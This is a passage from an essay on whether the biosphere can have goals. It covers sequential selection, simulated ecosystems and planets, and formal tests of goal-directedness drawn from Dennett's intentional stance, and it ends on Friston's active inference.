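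This test and the feedback test give very different results for oxygen. If Boyle and colleagues are right about the Great Oxidation, the rise of oxygen may have had a function for the cycle that produced it, since it drove out competitors. But they regard the feedbacks that later held oxygen at a high level as independent of the selection that produced photosynthesis. The steady level of oxygen is therefore one of the worst candidates for a goal of the biosphere if a goal requires a history of selection, even though it is one of the best if goals are outcomes that a system restores.

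## Selection and chance when there is only one system

Even a system with no rivals can reach stability by trial and error. In the late 1940s W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, built a machine that did this. Some defenders of the Gaia hypothesis think the Earth has done something similar.

### A machine that rewires itself

Ashby built a machine he called the homeostat from four Second World War bomb-navigation devices, according to *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales* (Lenton, Daines and colleagues, 2018). Each unit carried a pivoted magnet and sent the other three a current that depended on the magnet's position. The currents moved the magnets, which changed the currents. With some wirings the magnets settled at the centre and returned there after a push, but with others a small movement grew until the magnets swung far out.

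When a magnet in Ashby's homeostat swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch moved to a new position and changed the currents reaching that magnet's unit. Ashby had taken the settings from a table of random numbers, so the new wiring was not chosen to improve on the last one. If the magnet still swung too far, the switch moved again. The changes stopped once a wiring happened to hold the magnets near the centre. Four switches with 25 positions each allowed 390,625 wirings.

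Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round makes every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat would also make the roll worse at first, but the growing roll would trigger new connections until one levelled the plane. In another test, Ashby tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of when he built the machine. The old wiring became unstable, and the homeostat switched connections until it reached a wiring that worked with the fibre in place.

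The homeostat does more than a thermostat because it can replace a way of correcting errors that has stopped working. But Ashby chose the 45-degree limit, and his machine could fail any number of times without damage. If a planet becomes too hot or too cold for life, the failure may be permanent.

### The same process on a planet

In 2007 Betts and Lenton proposed that the Earth had gone through a process like the homeostat's, which they called sequential selection. Lenton and colleagues set out the process in 2018 as a sequence of steps:

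1. Life begins, and evolution produces new kinds of organism that change the environment.
2. If a change helps life to grow, the growth strengthens the change until conditions pass their best point. Any further change then slows growth, and the system settles.
3. If a change harms life and nothing checks it in time, the planet approaches the limits of habitability. Most organisms die, perhaps under global ice, but a few survive in refuges such as hot springs.
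4. The survivors spread and evolve, and the process begins again.

A stable state lasts until a new kind of organism or an outside shock disrupts it. Lenton and colleagues proposed this mechanism for gases that mix through the whole atmosphere, which selection among ecosystems cannot regulate. They describe it as "satisficing rather than optimising", because it keeps any arrangement that works but cannot refine it. It may also be slow. Adding units to the homeostat lengthened its search, and a planet has many more than four variables.

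### Why a trend needs memory

Stable states take up most of a system's history even if the system never improves. Arthur and Nicholson (2024), in *Does Gaia Play Dice?*, demonstrate this with a game. A player rolls a ten-sided die, waits as many steps as the number it shows, and rolls again. The average roll is 5.5. Someone who looks at the table at a random moment will see a higher number on average, because a ten stays there for ten steps and a one for only one step:

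$$\frac{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 10^2}{1 + 2 + \dots + 10} = \frac{385}{55} = 7$$

After the first few rolls, this average stays at 7 however long the game goes on. An observer who finds the Earth in a stable state therefore has no reason to conclude that it has become more stable.

In another version of the game, the die starts with one side and gains a side whenever it lands on its highest number. A die with $M$ sides takes $M$ rolls on average to do this, and each roll lasts $(M+1)/2$ steps on average, so the stage lasts about $M(M+1)/2$ steps. Adding up the stages gives roughly $M = \sqrt[3]{6t}$ after $t$ steps. The average number on the table is about 12 after 1,000 steps and 25 after 8,000. It keeps rising, but more and more slowly, because high numbers leave less time for new rolls.

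Each roll of the growing die starts from the results of earlier rolls. Arthur and Nicholson (2022), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, suggest three ways in which life on Earth could similarly preserve earlier gains through a catastrophe. Microbes can lie dormant for very long periods, species can survive in small refuges, and microbes can pass useful genes to unrelated species before dying out.

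Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calculates how much difference it makes to retain partial successes. He adapts an example from Dawkins, a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters that opens only on the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel". Someone who spun every wheel at random once a second would need about $10^{25}$ years to open it. If each wheel stays put once it is correct, the lock opens within about ten minutes on average, even if the wheels have to be set correctly in a fixed order. The process needs only one lock, without competition or reproduction.

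Memory can be imperfect, but Arthur shows that it has an *error threshold*. If correct wheels slip too often, the lock loses correct letters as fast as it gains them, and the search is effectively random again. A catastrophe that wiped out nearly all of life's diversity would have the same effect on a planet.

### A particle in ever larger boxes

Arthur and Nicholson also explain the trend in terms of entropy. A *macro-state* is the overall condition of a system, such as a planet's mean temperature and its total amount of life. A *micro-state* is one exact arrangement of the parts that produces that condition. The entropy of a macro-state is the logarithm of the number $W$ of its micro-states:

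$$S = \ln W$$

A system that wanders at random among its micro-states will spend most of its time in the macro-states that contain the most of them.

Arthur and Nicholson picture a particle bouncing around a row of connected boxes, each larger than the one before. Suppose there are three boxes, with 10, 100 and 1,000 positions. The middle box has two doorways and the others have one each. In each step, the particle's chance of passing through any one doorway is 1 divided by the number of positions in its box.

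| Box | Positions ($W$) | Entropy ($\ln W$) | Average stay | Share of time in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 2.3 | 10 steps | 0.9% |
| Middle | 100 | 4.6 | 50 steps | 9.0% |
| Large | 1,000 | 6.9 | 1,000 steps | 90.1% |

A particle that starts in the small box takes 120 steps on average to reach the large one, and then usually stays there for a long time. From the middle box it is as likely to go back as forward, even though it looks as if something were pushing it to the right.

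The trend depends on the order of the boxes. If their sizes were random, as in sequential selection without memory, the particle would still spend most of its time in large boxes but would not tend to move in either direction. The trend also ends when the particle reaches the last box, so a lasting trend requires a supply of larger ones. Lenton answers that a biosphere makes larger boxes itself. New forms of photosynthesis and better recycling support more organisms of more kinds, which increases the number of possible arrangements. Life can also shrink its box, for example by freezing the planet, but he expects it to spend less time in such states.

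The boxes do not show that a state with more possible arrangements is better for life. The evidence for that comes from simulated ecosystems.

### What the simulated ecosystems did

The Tangled Nature model, which Christensen and colleagues introduced in 2002, simulates individual organisms. Each belongs to one of about a million possible species, which the model represents as strings of 20 binary digits. Organisms copy themselves, occasionally with errors, and die at random. Each species directly helps or harms about a quarter of the others, by random amounts. In the model's simplest form, the fitness of species $i$ is

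$$f_i = \sum_j J_{ij}\,n_j - \mu N$$

Here $J_{ij}$ is the effect of species $j$ on species $i$, $n_j$ is the share of all organisms that belong to species $j$, and $N$ is the total population. The constant $\mu$, which Arthur and Nicholson set to 0.1, determines how much crowding slows growth. They also let each species improve or degrade the shared environment.

A typical run settles into a *core* of a few abundant species that help one another and a *cloud* of many rare ones. Eventually a mutant spreads at the core's expense. If the mutant depends on the core, it then declines too, and a new core forms from whatever is left. Arthur and Nicholson call this a quake. Quakes are harder to start in a large population. The crowding term $\mu N$ is 50 when there are 500 organisms and 100 when there are 1,000, so a mutant in the larger population needs about twice as much help from existing species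 to spread.

Arthur and Nicholson ran the model 1,000 times under each of three sets of rules. Without mutation, the average population of the surviving runs rose, but only because runs with small populations died out. When they replaced each extinct system with a fresh set of species, extinctions became rarer because they kept replacing systems until a durable one appeared. Starting with more species gave better results in both cases.

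With mutation and a single starting species, population and diversity rose on average *within* runs, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. Quakes became less frequent, and most runs survived to the end. The cloud acted as the memory, because a larger population carried more rare species, from which a better core could form after the next quake.

Arthur and Nicholson define Gaia as a tendency towards more life, diversity, stability and habitability. They measured habitability by how much the species improved their shared environment. This measure was consistently positive but did not clearly increase over time, a weaker result than the theory suggests.

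In *A Gaian Habitable Zone*, Arthur and Nicholson (2023) tested regulation more directly by adding a temperature. Each species warmed or cooled the planet by a random amount, and all did best at 100 units. This preference could not evolve, so the organisms could not adapt to the heat. Without life the planet would have been at 105 units, where the species' effects on one another were at about 14 per cent of full strength. Over 1,000 runs the average temperature fell towards 100. About 9 per cent of the runs ended in extinction, compared with 3 per cent when the lifeless temperature was 100. Among the survivors, the share at or below 100 units grew as hot systems went through quakes and became cooler. Extinction alone cannot explain this growth, so it is the best evidence from these models that memory can produce regulation.

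The Flask model gives a different picture of what survives a collapse. In its single-flask version, the microbes' genes determine which nutrients they take in, what they excrete and how they affect conditions such as temperature. Microbes that can live on others' waste do well, so the population soon recycles its nutrients. Sometimes the microbes change their surroundings so quickly that the population crashes. In a run that Lenton describes, recycling returned after the crash with much the same division of labour, because the genes for each step had survived, but the non-nutrient conditions settled at new values. Across many runs, extinctions became rarer with time.

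The models show that a single system can become more stable without competing against others, but neither simulates the Earth, so they don't show how strong the effect has been on a real planet. Their designers supplied a steady stream of mutations, and in Tangled Nature the link between diversity and stability depends on enough helpful interactions being available.

### Training and admission

Hermida and Okasha accept that these ideas make sense but deny that they are Darwinian. They use the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of a school class in which every child is unusually good at music. If each child has had intensive training from an early age, that would explain why each of them plays well rather than badly. If the school instead admits only children who pass a difficult music exam, that would explain why the class contains these children rather than others who play badly, but not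 how any of them became good.

The training explanation is *transformational* because it describes how individuals changed, while the exam explanation is *variational* because it describes how a group came to have its members. Hermida and Okasha argue that natural selection always gives variational explanations, even when the group has only one member left. When a single dodo remained, selection still explained why the population consisted of a flightless bird instead of a different bird that could fly.

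Sequential selection explains why life on Earth has stabilising feedbacks when that same life might have lacked them. It does not explain why the Earth has this biosphere instead of another. It is therefore like the musical training, and Hermida and Okasha conclude that it cannot produce adaptations in the biosphere.

Lenton accepts that a single Gaia cannot evolve by natural selection at the level of the whole system. Arthur and Wilkinson think this does not matter, because a theory of Gaia has to be consistent with Darwin's theory and with thermodynamics but does not have to be derived from either. Similarly, meteorologists predict the weather without using the equations of quantum mechanics. Arthur and Wilkinson argue that whether persistence explains something in nature does not depend on whether biologists call it Darwinian.

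They are right about explanation, and Hermida and Okasha themselves say that transformational explanations can have scientific merit. Whether a process is called natural selection matters more when attributing purposes. Sequential selection is not natural selection, and anyone who says that the biosphere regulates the climate the way a heart pumps blood is relying on natural selection to supply the function.

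### One planet and one toss of a coin

Hermida and Okasha have another objection, which would apply even if sequential selection were Darwinian. Suppose a slightly uneven coin tends to land heads, and someone tosses it once and gets heads. The result may be due to the coin's shape or to chance, and one toss cannot show which. Likewise, a biosphere might acquire a protective feature and then survive, but not *because* of that feature. In a population, biologists can compare members that have the feature with those that lack it, but they cannot do this with a single biosphere.

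The comparison with a single toss slightly understates the available evidence. The Earth has gone through many disturbances, and geologists can study whether a feedback opposed them, much as someone could measure the coin's shape. Finding such a feedback would show that the Earth had some protection, but not how likely it was to survive.

We can infer little about those odds from life's survival alone because of *observer selection*. Observers can exist only on a planet that has stayed habitable long enough for them to evolve. Even if nearly all planets with life lost it early, any observers would still find themselves on one of the few exceptions.

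Tyrrell (2020), in *Chance played a role in determining whether Earth stayed habitable*, simulated a large population of planets to see how luck and feedback might combine. The temperature $T$ of each planet changed at the rate

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = f(T) + \phi t$$

The function $f(T)$ combines all the planet's feedbacks, and $\phi t$ is a slow push towards warming or cooling, such as that from a brightening star. Tyrrell chose both at random, with no bias towards stability. Random shocks represented events such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions. A run succeeded if the temperature stayed between −10 and 60 °C for 3 billion years.

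He created 100,000 planets and ran each of them 100 times, with a new starting temperature and new shocks each time. 8,710 planets succeeded at least once, and only one succeeded every time. Most of this table is derived from rounded figures that the University of Southampton (2020) gave for how often the others succeeded.

| Successful runs out of 100 | Number of planets |
|---|---|
| None | 91,290 |
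| 1 to 9 | about 4,500 |
| 10 to 49 | about 3,500 |
| 50 to 99 | about 700 |
| 100 | 1 |

Both luck and feedbacks affected whether a planet succeeded, in the main simulation and in all 37 variants that Tyrrell tried. Success rates differed more between planets than luck alone would explain, yet some planets succeeded in some runs and failed in others, which would not happen if only feedbacks mattered. In separate tests, a planet with no feedbacks failed in all 1,000 runs, while one that he had designed to be as stable as possible never failed.

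The best comparison with the Earth is a planet that succeeded on its first run. Such planets had a 39 per cent chance of succeeding again, compared with a success rate of 1.45 per cent across all 10 million runs. A single success is therefore good evidence that a planet has helpful feedbacks, but most planets that succeeded once would fail if run again with different luck.

These percentages do not apply directly to the Earth, because they depend on the range of feedbacks and shocks Tyrrell chose. His main simulation also kept each planet's feedbacks fixed, so it cannot test whether life makes a planet safer over time. It does not separate biological feedbacks from non-biological ones such as silicate weathering.

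Arthur thinks that luck is a poor explanation for Gaia. The Milky Way has roughly $10^{12}$ stars, most of them probably with planets, but a trillion random tries do not go far. On the combination lock, they would be enough to find a phrase of only about eight letters, since

$$\frac{\log 10^{12}}{\log 26} \approx 8.5$$

A system of interlocking chemical cycles, he argues, is surely more complex than that.

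This calculation rules out luck only if very few arrangements can keep a planet habitable, and Arthur allows that there may be many. In Tyrrell's simulation, random feedbacks kept about 9 per cent of planets habitable in at least one run, and Dyke and Weaver found that organisms with random traits often stabilise their environment. Chance could hardly have assembled the Earth's cycles in one step, but it may well have determined whether they were enough to keep the planet habitable.

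### Looking for a trend on other planets

A sample of inhabited planets would remove the problem of having only one example. Lenton predicts that a tendency towards stability would make detectable biospheres much more common, because more of them would last long enough to alter their atmospheres. He admits that nobody can yet say how many to expect by chance, partly because nobody knows how easily life begins. He therefore relies more on whether inhabited planets cluster near the inner edge of the habitable zone.

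Such a cluster would show that some biospheres prolong their own survival, but not that they *tend* to get better at it. Some might have started with good feedbacks by luck and outlasted the rest. This effect can be strong. Among Tyrrell's planets, the success rate rose from 1.45 per cent to 39 per cent for those that had already survived once, although none had improved.

*Does Gaia Play Dice?* offers a better way to tell the two explanations apart. Under both, older biospheres should on average leave stronger chemical traces in their planets' atmospheres. But if biospheres improve with age, the proportion of planets with life should stay about the same as planets get older, whereas if the weak biospheres simply die out, it should fall. Arthur and Nicholson warn that changes in the stars would complicate the comparison.

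### Whether a tendency towards stability is a goal

Even if astronomers confirmed the trend, it would not follow that biospheres have stability as a goal, because some lifeless materials, which have no goals, show the same trend. Lenton notes that when a magnetic field slowly penetrates certain superconductors, the material passes through a series of increasingly stable states.

There is a stronger case for attributing a goal to the homeostat than to a planet, because the homeostat keeps changing until its magnets are within a particular range. Nothing sets such a range for a planet. A frozen or scorched planet can be stable, and Lenton and colleagues point out that sequential selection in its simplest form does not require any biosphere to survive. Since the process could end equally well with a dead planet, it is not directed at keeping a planet alive.

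The case for attributing a goal to a system is stronger if the system has memory. A purpose can arise within one individual. For example, a pianist's fingers move as they do *in order to* produce certain notes, because practice kept the movements that produced them. In the Tangled Nature model, a core of species that supports a large population lasts longer because that population keeps newcomers out. The core's effect on the amount of life therefore helps explain why it is still there.

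But Boorse's leaking hose also persists because of its effect, and it has no function on Millikan's account because it is not a copy of anything. A new core in Tangled Nature usually has no function for the same reason, since its species differ from the old core's and support one another differently. The recycling in the Flask model comes closer to having one, because the same genes rebuild the same steps after a crash. If anything in these models has a goal, it is the nutrient cycle, which returns in much the same form, rather than the climate, which depends on which organisms happen to survive.

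## Predictive success as a test of having a goal

Someone who doesn't know how a chess computer works can still predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. From the 1970s on, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that this kind of success justifies attributing a goal. In his view, a system has a goal if assuming that it pursues that goal predicts its behavior better than the alternatives do.

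The test does not depend on how a system originated. On Millikan's account, the heart of a person's accidental double has no function because it has no evolutionary history, but an observer could still use the double's desire for breakfast to predict that it will walk to the kitchen. A biosphere with no ancestors or rivals could therefore pass the test.

### Three ways to predict

Dennett described three strategies for prediction, which he called stances. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and facts about what a thing is made of. The *design stance* assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, people expect an alarm clock to ring when it is set to, even if they don't know how it keeps time. The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, then predicts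 that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

The intentional stance is easy to use, but its predictions are often imprecise. Dennett (1991) wrote in *Real Patterns* that in chess it can usually rule out only 90 per cent of the legal moves, which would leave three moves out of 30. Ruling out nine moves in ten still gives a good deal of information, $\log_2 10$ or about 3.3 bits per move, where a *bit* is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options.

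One can describe almost anything as a rational agent. In *True Believers* (1981), based on an Oxford lecture, Dennett imagined that his lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. This would explain why the lectern kept still, but Dennett objected that the description predicts nothing people did not already expect of furniture.

Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artefact that the intentional stance can fit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why it is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the set value, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the set value", so neither description has much advantage.

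Their other, clearer examples are a falling stone and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. Newton's laws predict the stone's parabolic path, but assuming that it wants to reach the ground does not. AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play well without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is short and predicts a lot. The network only reacts to the board, so a system can pass Dennett's test without planning ahead.

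### Patterns and compression

Critics asked whether beliefs and goals are real or just convenient fictions. Dennett compared them to centres of gravity, abstract points that help people predict how objects move. He contrasted these with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. This point is equally well defined but doesn't help people predict anything.

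To make the difference precise, Dennett used a picture of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternates runs of ten black dots with runs of ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. Some dots, chosen at random, are the wrong color. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but describing the bars and then listing the exceptions often takes fewer. Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

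The saving depends on the number of errors. If each dot has a chance $p$ of being wrong, the most compact code for the exceptions needs on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per dot. The table leaves out the few extra bits that describe the bars themselves.

| Chance that a dot is wrong | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
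| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 50 per cent the bars have disappeared, and no description based on them is shorter than the full list.

Sending a name for each picture, such as "F", would not usually make the message shorter than the list of dots. Dennett argued that the system of names would have to cover every possible picture. There are $2^{900}$ of them, so a typical name would be as long as the list.

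### What a goal adds in bits

The same arithmetic applies to behaviour. Suppose an animal repeatedly turns left or right, and an observer who assumes that it wants food predicts each turn with 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. Guessing costs one bit per turn, so the observer gains

$$1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

per turn, or 53 bits over 100 turns.

A second observer uses the rule "it turns towards the stronger smell" and is also right 90 per cent of the time. This rule gains 0.53 bits per turn too, so assuming a goal adds nothing. If the rule were right only 80 per cent of the time, it would gain 0.28 bits per turn, and assuming a goal would gain another 0.25. If the goal took 20 bits more to describe than the rule, its better predictions would make up for the longer description after about 80 turns.

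The size of the gain therefore depends on what the goal has to beat. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare it with chance. They start with a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, and predict that in situation $s$ the system will choose action $d$ with probability

$$P_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathrm{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathrm{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

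$\mathrm{E}[U \mid d,s]$ is the average value that the action would bring. The number $\beta$ stands for competence. At zero the system acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more reliably. For a single decision among $n$ actions, the score is the average improvement over guessing at the value of $\beta$ that predicts best:

$$\max_\beta\ \mathrm{E}\left[\log P_\beta(d \mid s) - \log\frac{1}{n}\right]$$

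Their example is a mouse that can move towards a piece of cheese or away from it. The mouse scores 0.28 bits if it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions, if it always does. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because a negative $\beta$ predicts it perfectly.

The score falls when a goal is easy to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid with a cliff by widening the target from one square to four. An agent that behaved perfectly scored lower as the target grew, because more behaviors would have reached it by accident.

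However, predicting behavior better than chance is a weak test of having a goal. A mouse that mechanically follows a smell scores as well as one that plans a route if both reach the cheese equally often.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues give the goal a stronger opponent. They compare two groups of models. An *agent* model says what the system is trying to achieve, and a *device* model says directly how it responds to each input. They begin by treating the two groups as equally likely. If $M_g$ and $M_d$ are the probabilities that the agent and device models gave to the observed behaviour, Bayes' rule gives

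$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid of walls and coloured balloons. The agent models allowed for four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device models predicted each move from the triangle's last move and what was in the square ahead. The table shows how many bits each group of models needed to encode the triangle's moves, converted from the natural logarithms in the paper. Fewer bits mean better predictions.

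| What the triangle did | Device models | Agent models |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that took a long detour still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device was unlikely to get there. The triangle that changed direction counted as an agent only when the models allowed goals to change. With a fixed goal, the agent models needed 133 bits and did worse than the device models. Each change of goal adds bits, so a model cannot explain every failure as a change of goal.

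In another trial, the triangle moved along the walls. A rule for turning whenever a wall was ahead predicted its path better than the assumption that it wanted to avoid the walls.

The random walk shows a weakness in comparing only two kinds of model. Guessing among the four directions takes 2 bits per step, or 200 bits in all. Both groups of models did worse than guessing, yet the formula gave a 92 per cent probability that the triangle was a device. A good test needs to compare a goal with chance as well as with a mechanism. It also needs strong device models. The ones used here had no information about the triangle's position on the grid, and a device model that included it might have learned the way to a balloon.

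### Consistency instead of prediction

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask instead whether a system's inner workings are *consistent* with solving a decision problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent cannot see the true state of its world. It receives signals that depend on that state, and its rewards depend on the state and its actions.

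Biehl and Virgo consider a machine with an internal state $m$, which changes with each input and determines the output $\omega(m)$. To interpret the machine as an agent, someone assigns to each internal state a belief $\psi(m)$, which gives the probability of each hidden state of an imagined world. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

- When an input changes $m$ to $m'$, the new belief $\psi(m')$ must be the one that Bayes' rule yields from the old belief and the input.
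- The output $\omega(m)$ must be the best action for the belief $\psi(m)$.

In their example, the imagined world is in either state 1 or state 2, and $m$ is a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as the probability of state 1. When $m$ is 0.5, the machine outputs 2. If it then receives input 1, its rules change $m$ to 0.648.

In the matching decision problem, the action leaves a 45 per cent chance that the world is in state 1. Input 1 has a probability of 0.9 in state 1 and 0.4 in state 2. Bayes' rule therefore gives

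$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = 0.648$$

which matches the machine.

This approach requires detailed knowledge of a system's inner workings, which Biehl and Virgo admit is a strong assumption. The beliefs it attributes to the system must be consistent but need not be true, so the world they describe may be nothing like the system's real surroundings. A system can therefore pass even if the interpretation doesn't help predict anything.

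### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show that when an observer knows only a system's outward behaviour, checking whether that behaviour is consistent with a goal rules out little. They interpret the system as trying to succeed at something at least once, in the environment it supposedly believes it is in. Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if nothing the system does could affect its chances of success, anything it does is optimal.

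Systems whose behaviour involves no randomness have a stronger property. For each of them, we can imagine an environment in which its actual behaviour is the only optimal one, because any departure from it would make success impossible. On this reading, Dennett's lectern stands still because it believes it would fail forever if it moved. Random behaviour can never be the only optimal behaviour, because if it is optimal, so is each of the behaviours it mixes.

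McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which interpretations are better or more natural, and they doubt that made-to-order interpretations are ever very useful. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

Dennett's reply about naming pictures also applies here. Stating the goal "do exactly this" requires listing everything the system does, so the description is as long as the behaviour. Naming one of four balloons as the goal takes only 2 bits, however long the path to it. The triviality result makes it useless to test only whether some goal fits, but we can still test how much a goal shortens the description.

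### Whether the gain is a fact about the system

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that measures of it show how well a model fits a system, not whether the system has a goal.

Some of their examples concern goals that behaviour cannot affect. If there is no cheese on the grid, a mouse looking for cheese cannot do better than one that wanders at random. If the cheese is replaced by a black hole that pulls the mouse in whichever way it goes, every path reaches it equally well. These cases are only a limited objection to the score, because MacDermott and colleagues present it as a measure of evidence, and a low score does not prove that there is no goal. An observer could still look for evidence of the goal by putting the same mouse on a grid that contains cheese.

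Their argument that prediction cannot identify an exact goal is harder to answer. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or a meal for later. These goals predict the same behaviour until someone tests a case where they differ, and there is always another distinction to test. An observer can therefore measure how well a broad goal predicts behaviour, but should not expect to find a single exact goal.

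They also point out that the measure assumes one decision-maker in surroundings that do not respond strategically. When two mice compete for cheese, each must guess what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This would be a serious practical problem for the biosphere, whose parts constantly affect one another, although the measure could still have a definite value there.

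Looking for the goal inside the system does not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then used classifiers to try to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because systems can pursue the same goal in many different ways, although they accept that the classifiers may have been at fault. Dennett's test does not require an internal representation, so a system could pass even if no part of it contained a plan.

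An agent is commonly defined as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to its inputs. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer, and calls the whole set of choices a reference frame. On the choice of boundary, the physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick someone is using can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. On the choice of goal, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C can count as having the goal of doing so, and even a rock can count as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

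A natural reply is that a fact can depend on a frame. A passenger has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and both can be measured. Similarly, observers who agree on the boundary, the data and the models to compare should all calculate the same gain in bits. They would find no gain for the broken thermostat, because "it always sets the room to 20 °C" predicts just as well without a goal. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a good way to choose between frames.

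This reply only partly works. Physicists have a rule for converting a speed from one frame to another, but there is no such rule for converting a predictive gain over one rival model into the gain over another. A strong enough rival could remove the gain. For example, an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete physical description of a mouse and its surroundings could predict the mouse's movements without assuming that it has the goal of getting cheese.

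Orseau and colleagues describe a related limit. If models aren't penalized for computing time, a device model can include a program that works out the best way to reach any given goal, so the agent model's advantage can never exceed the length of that program. The advantage can be much larger when models are also penalized for computing time.

But a device model that contains a goal and a program for pursuing it does not eliminate the goal, because the short description of the system still mentions the outcome. Part of Dennett's claim therefore survives, namely that the shortest usable descriptions of behaviour mention an outcome for some systems but not for others. This is a fact about the system's behaviour, but it is incomplete without specifying which other descriptions the goal-based one is shorter than.

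### What a goal for the Earth would predict

To apply the test to Gaia, someone must first decide where the biosphere ends. The gases that organisms release are the biosphere's actions if it consists only of organisms, but are internal to it if it includes the air, as Lovelock thought. Someone must also choose the outcome and the rival models. The obvious rival is a feedback model, which describes how life, air and rock affect one another without assigning a goal to the whole.

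Suppose observers of Daisyworld know only that its sun is somewhere in the range where both kinds of daisy survive. Without life, the planet's mean temperature could be anywhere between 6 and 52 °C. If every degree is equally likely, specifying the temperature to the nearest degree takes $\log_2 46$, or about 5.5 bits. With daisies, the range is only 19 to 26 °C, so it takes about 2.8 bits. An observer who assumed that the planet aimed at a comfortable temperature, give or take a few degrees, would therefore save about 2.7 bits on each reading.

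However, simply stating that the temperature stays between 19 and 26 °C saves just as much. The feedback model does far better than both. It predicts the actual temperature from the sun's brightness and shows when regulation will collapse. Nobody could work out either of these from the goal alone.

Attributing a goal to a system is most useful for prediction when the system's usual means of reaching that goal fail. Someone who knows that a commuter wants to get to work can predict that she will look for a bus if her train is cancelled, even without having seen her take one. If the biosphere aimed at a certain temperature, blocking one cooling process should bring another into action, including processes that nobody had included in a feedback model. A feedback model predicts compensation only through the loops it contains.

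The Earth's record offers little support for predictions of this sort. Lovelock looked for dimethyl sulphide and found it, but he expected such a gas because of a gap in the sulphur cycle, not because of a planetary goal. The idea that the gas held the temperature steady depended more directly on Gaian thinking, but later evidence that Kirchner cites counts against it.

Supporters can keep attributing a goal to a system after a failed prediction by changing the target, as Lovelock did with the ice ages. As in the balloon experiment, a system may change its goals, but each change makes the description longer, so an account that changes the target after every failure soon loses any saving in length. Supporters can also choose a broader target, such as keeping the planet habitable, but as with the wider target on the cliff grid, reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of having aimed at it.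 Even without life, silicate weathering would have kept much of the planet habitable.

Nobody can calculate a score for the actual Earth, because the method of MacDermott and colleagues requires running different behaviours in the same environment, which is possible for a simulated planet but not for the real one. On the evidence so far, the idea of a planetary goal has been more useful for suggesting research than for making predictions. When that research succeeds, it identifies a mechanism, which scientists then use to make predictions.

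### Active inference and the biosphere

The *free energy principle* provides a more ambitious way to treat the biosphere as an agent. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the principle as a theory of the brain, and he and others later extended it to other systems that keep themselves intact.

The principle starts by drawing a statistical boundary, called a *Markov blanket*, around a system. Let $\mu$ be the states inside, $\eta$ the states outside and $b$ the states of the blanket. The blanket separates inside from outside if

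$$p(\mu, \eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b)$$

This means that someone who already knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The blanket consists of a *sensory* part, through which the outside affects the inside, and an *active* part, through which the inside affects the outside.

A system that lasts must spend most of its time in a limited range of states. In this theory, the *surprise* of a sensory state $s$ is $-\ln p(s)$, which is large when the state is improbable for that system. *Free energy* is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. A system that does this will look as if it had a model of its surroundings and acted to make the model's predictions come true. Friston calls this *active inference*.

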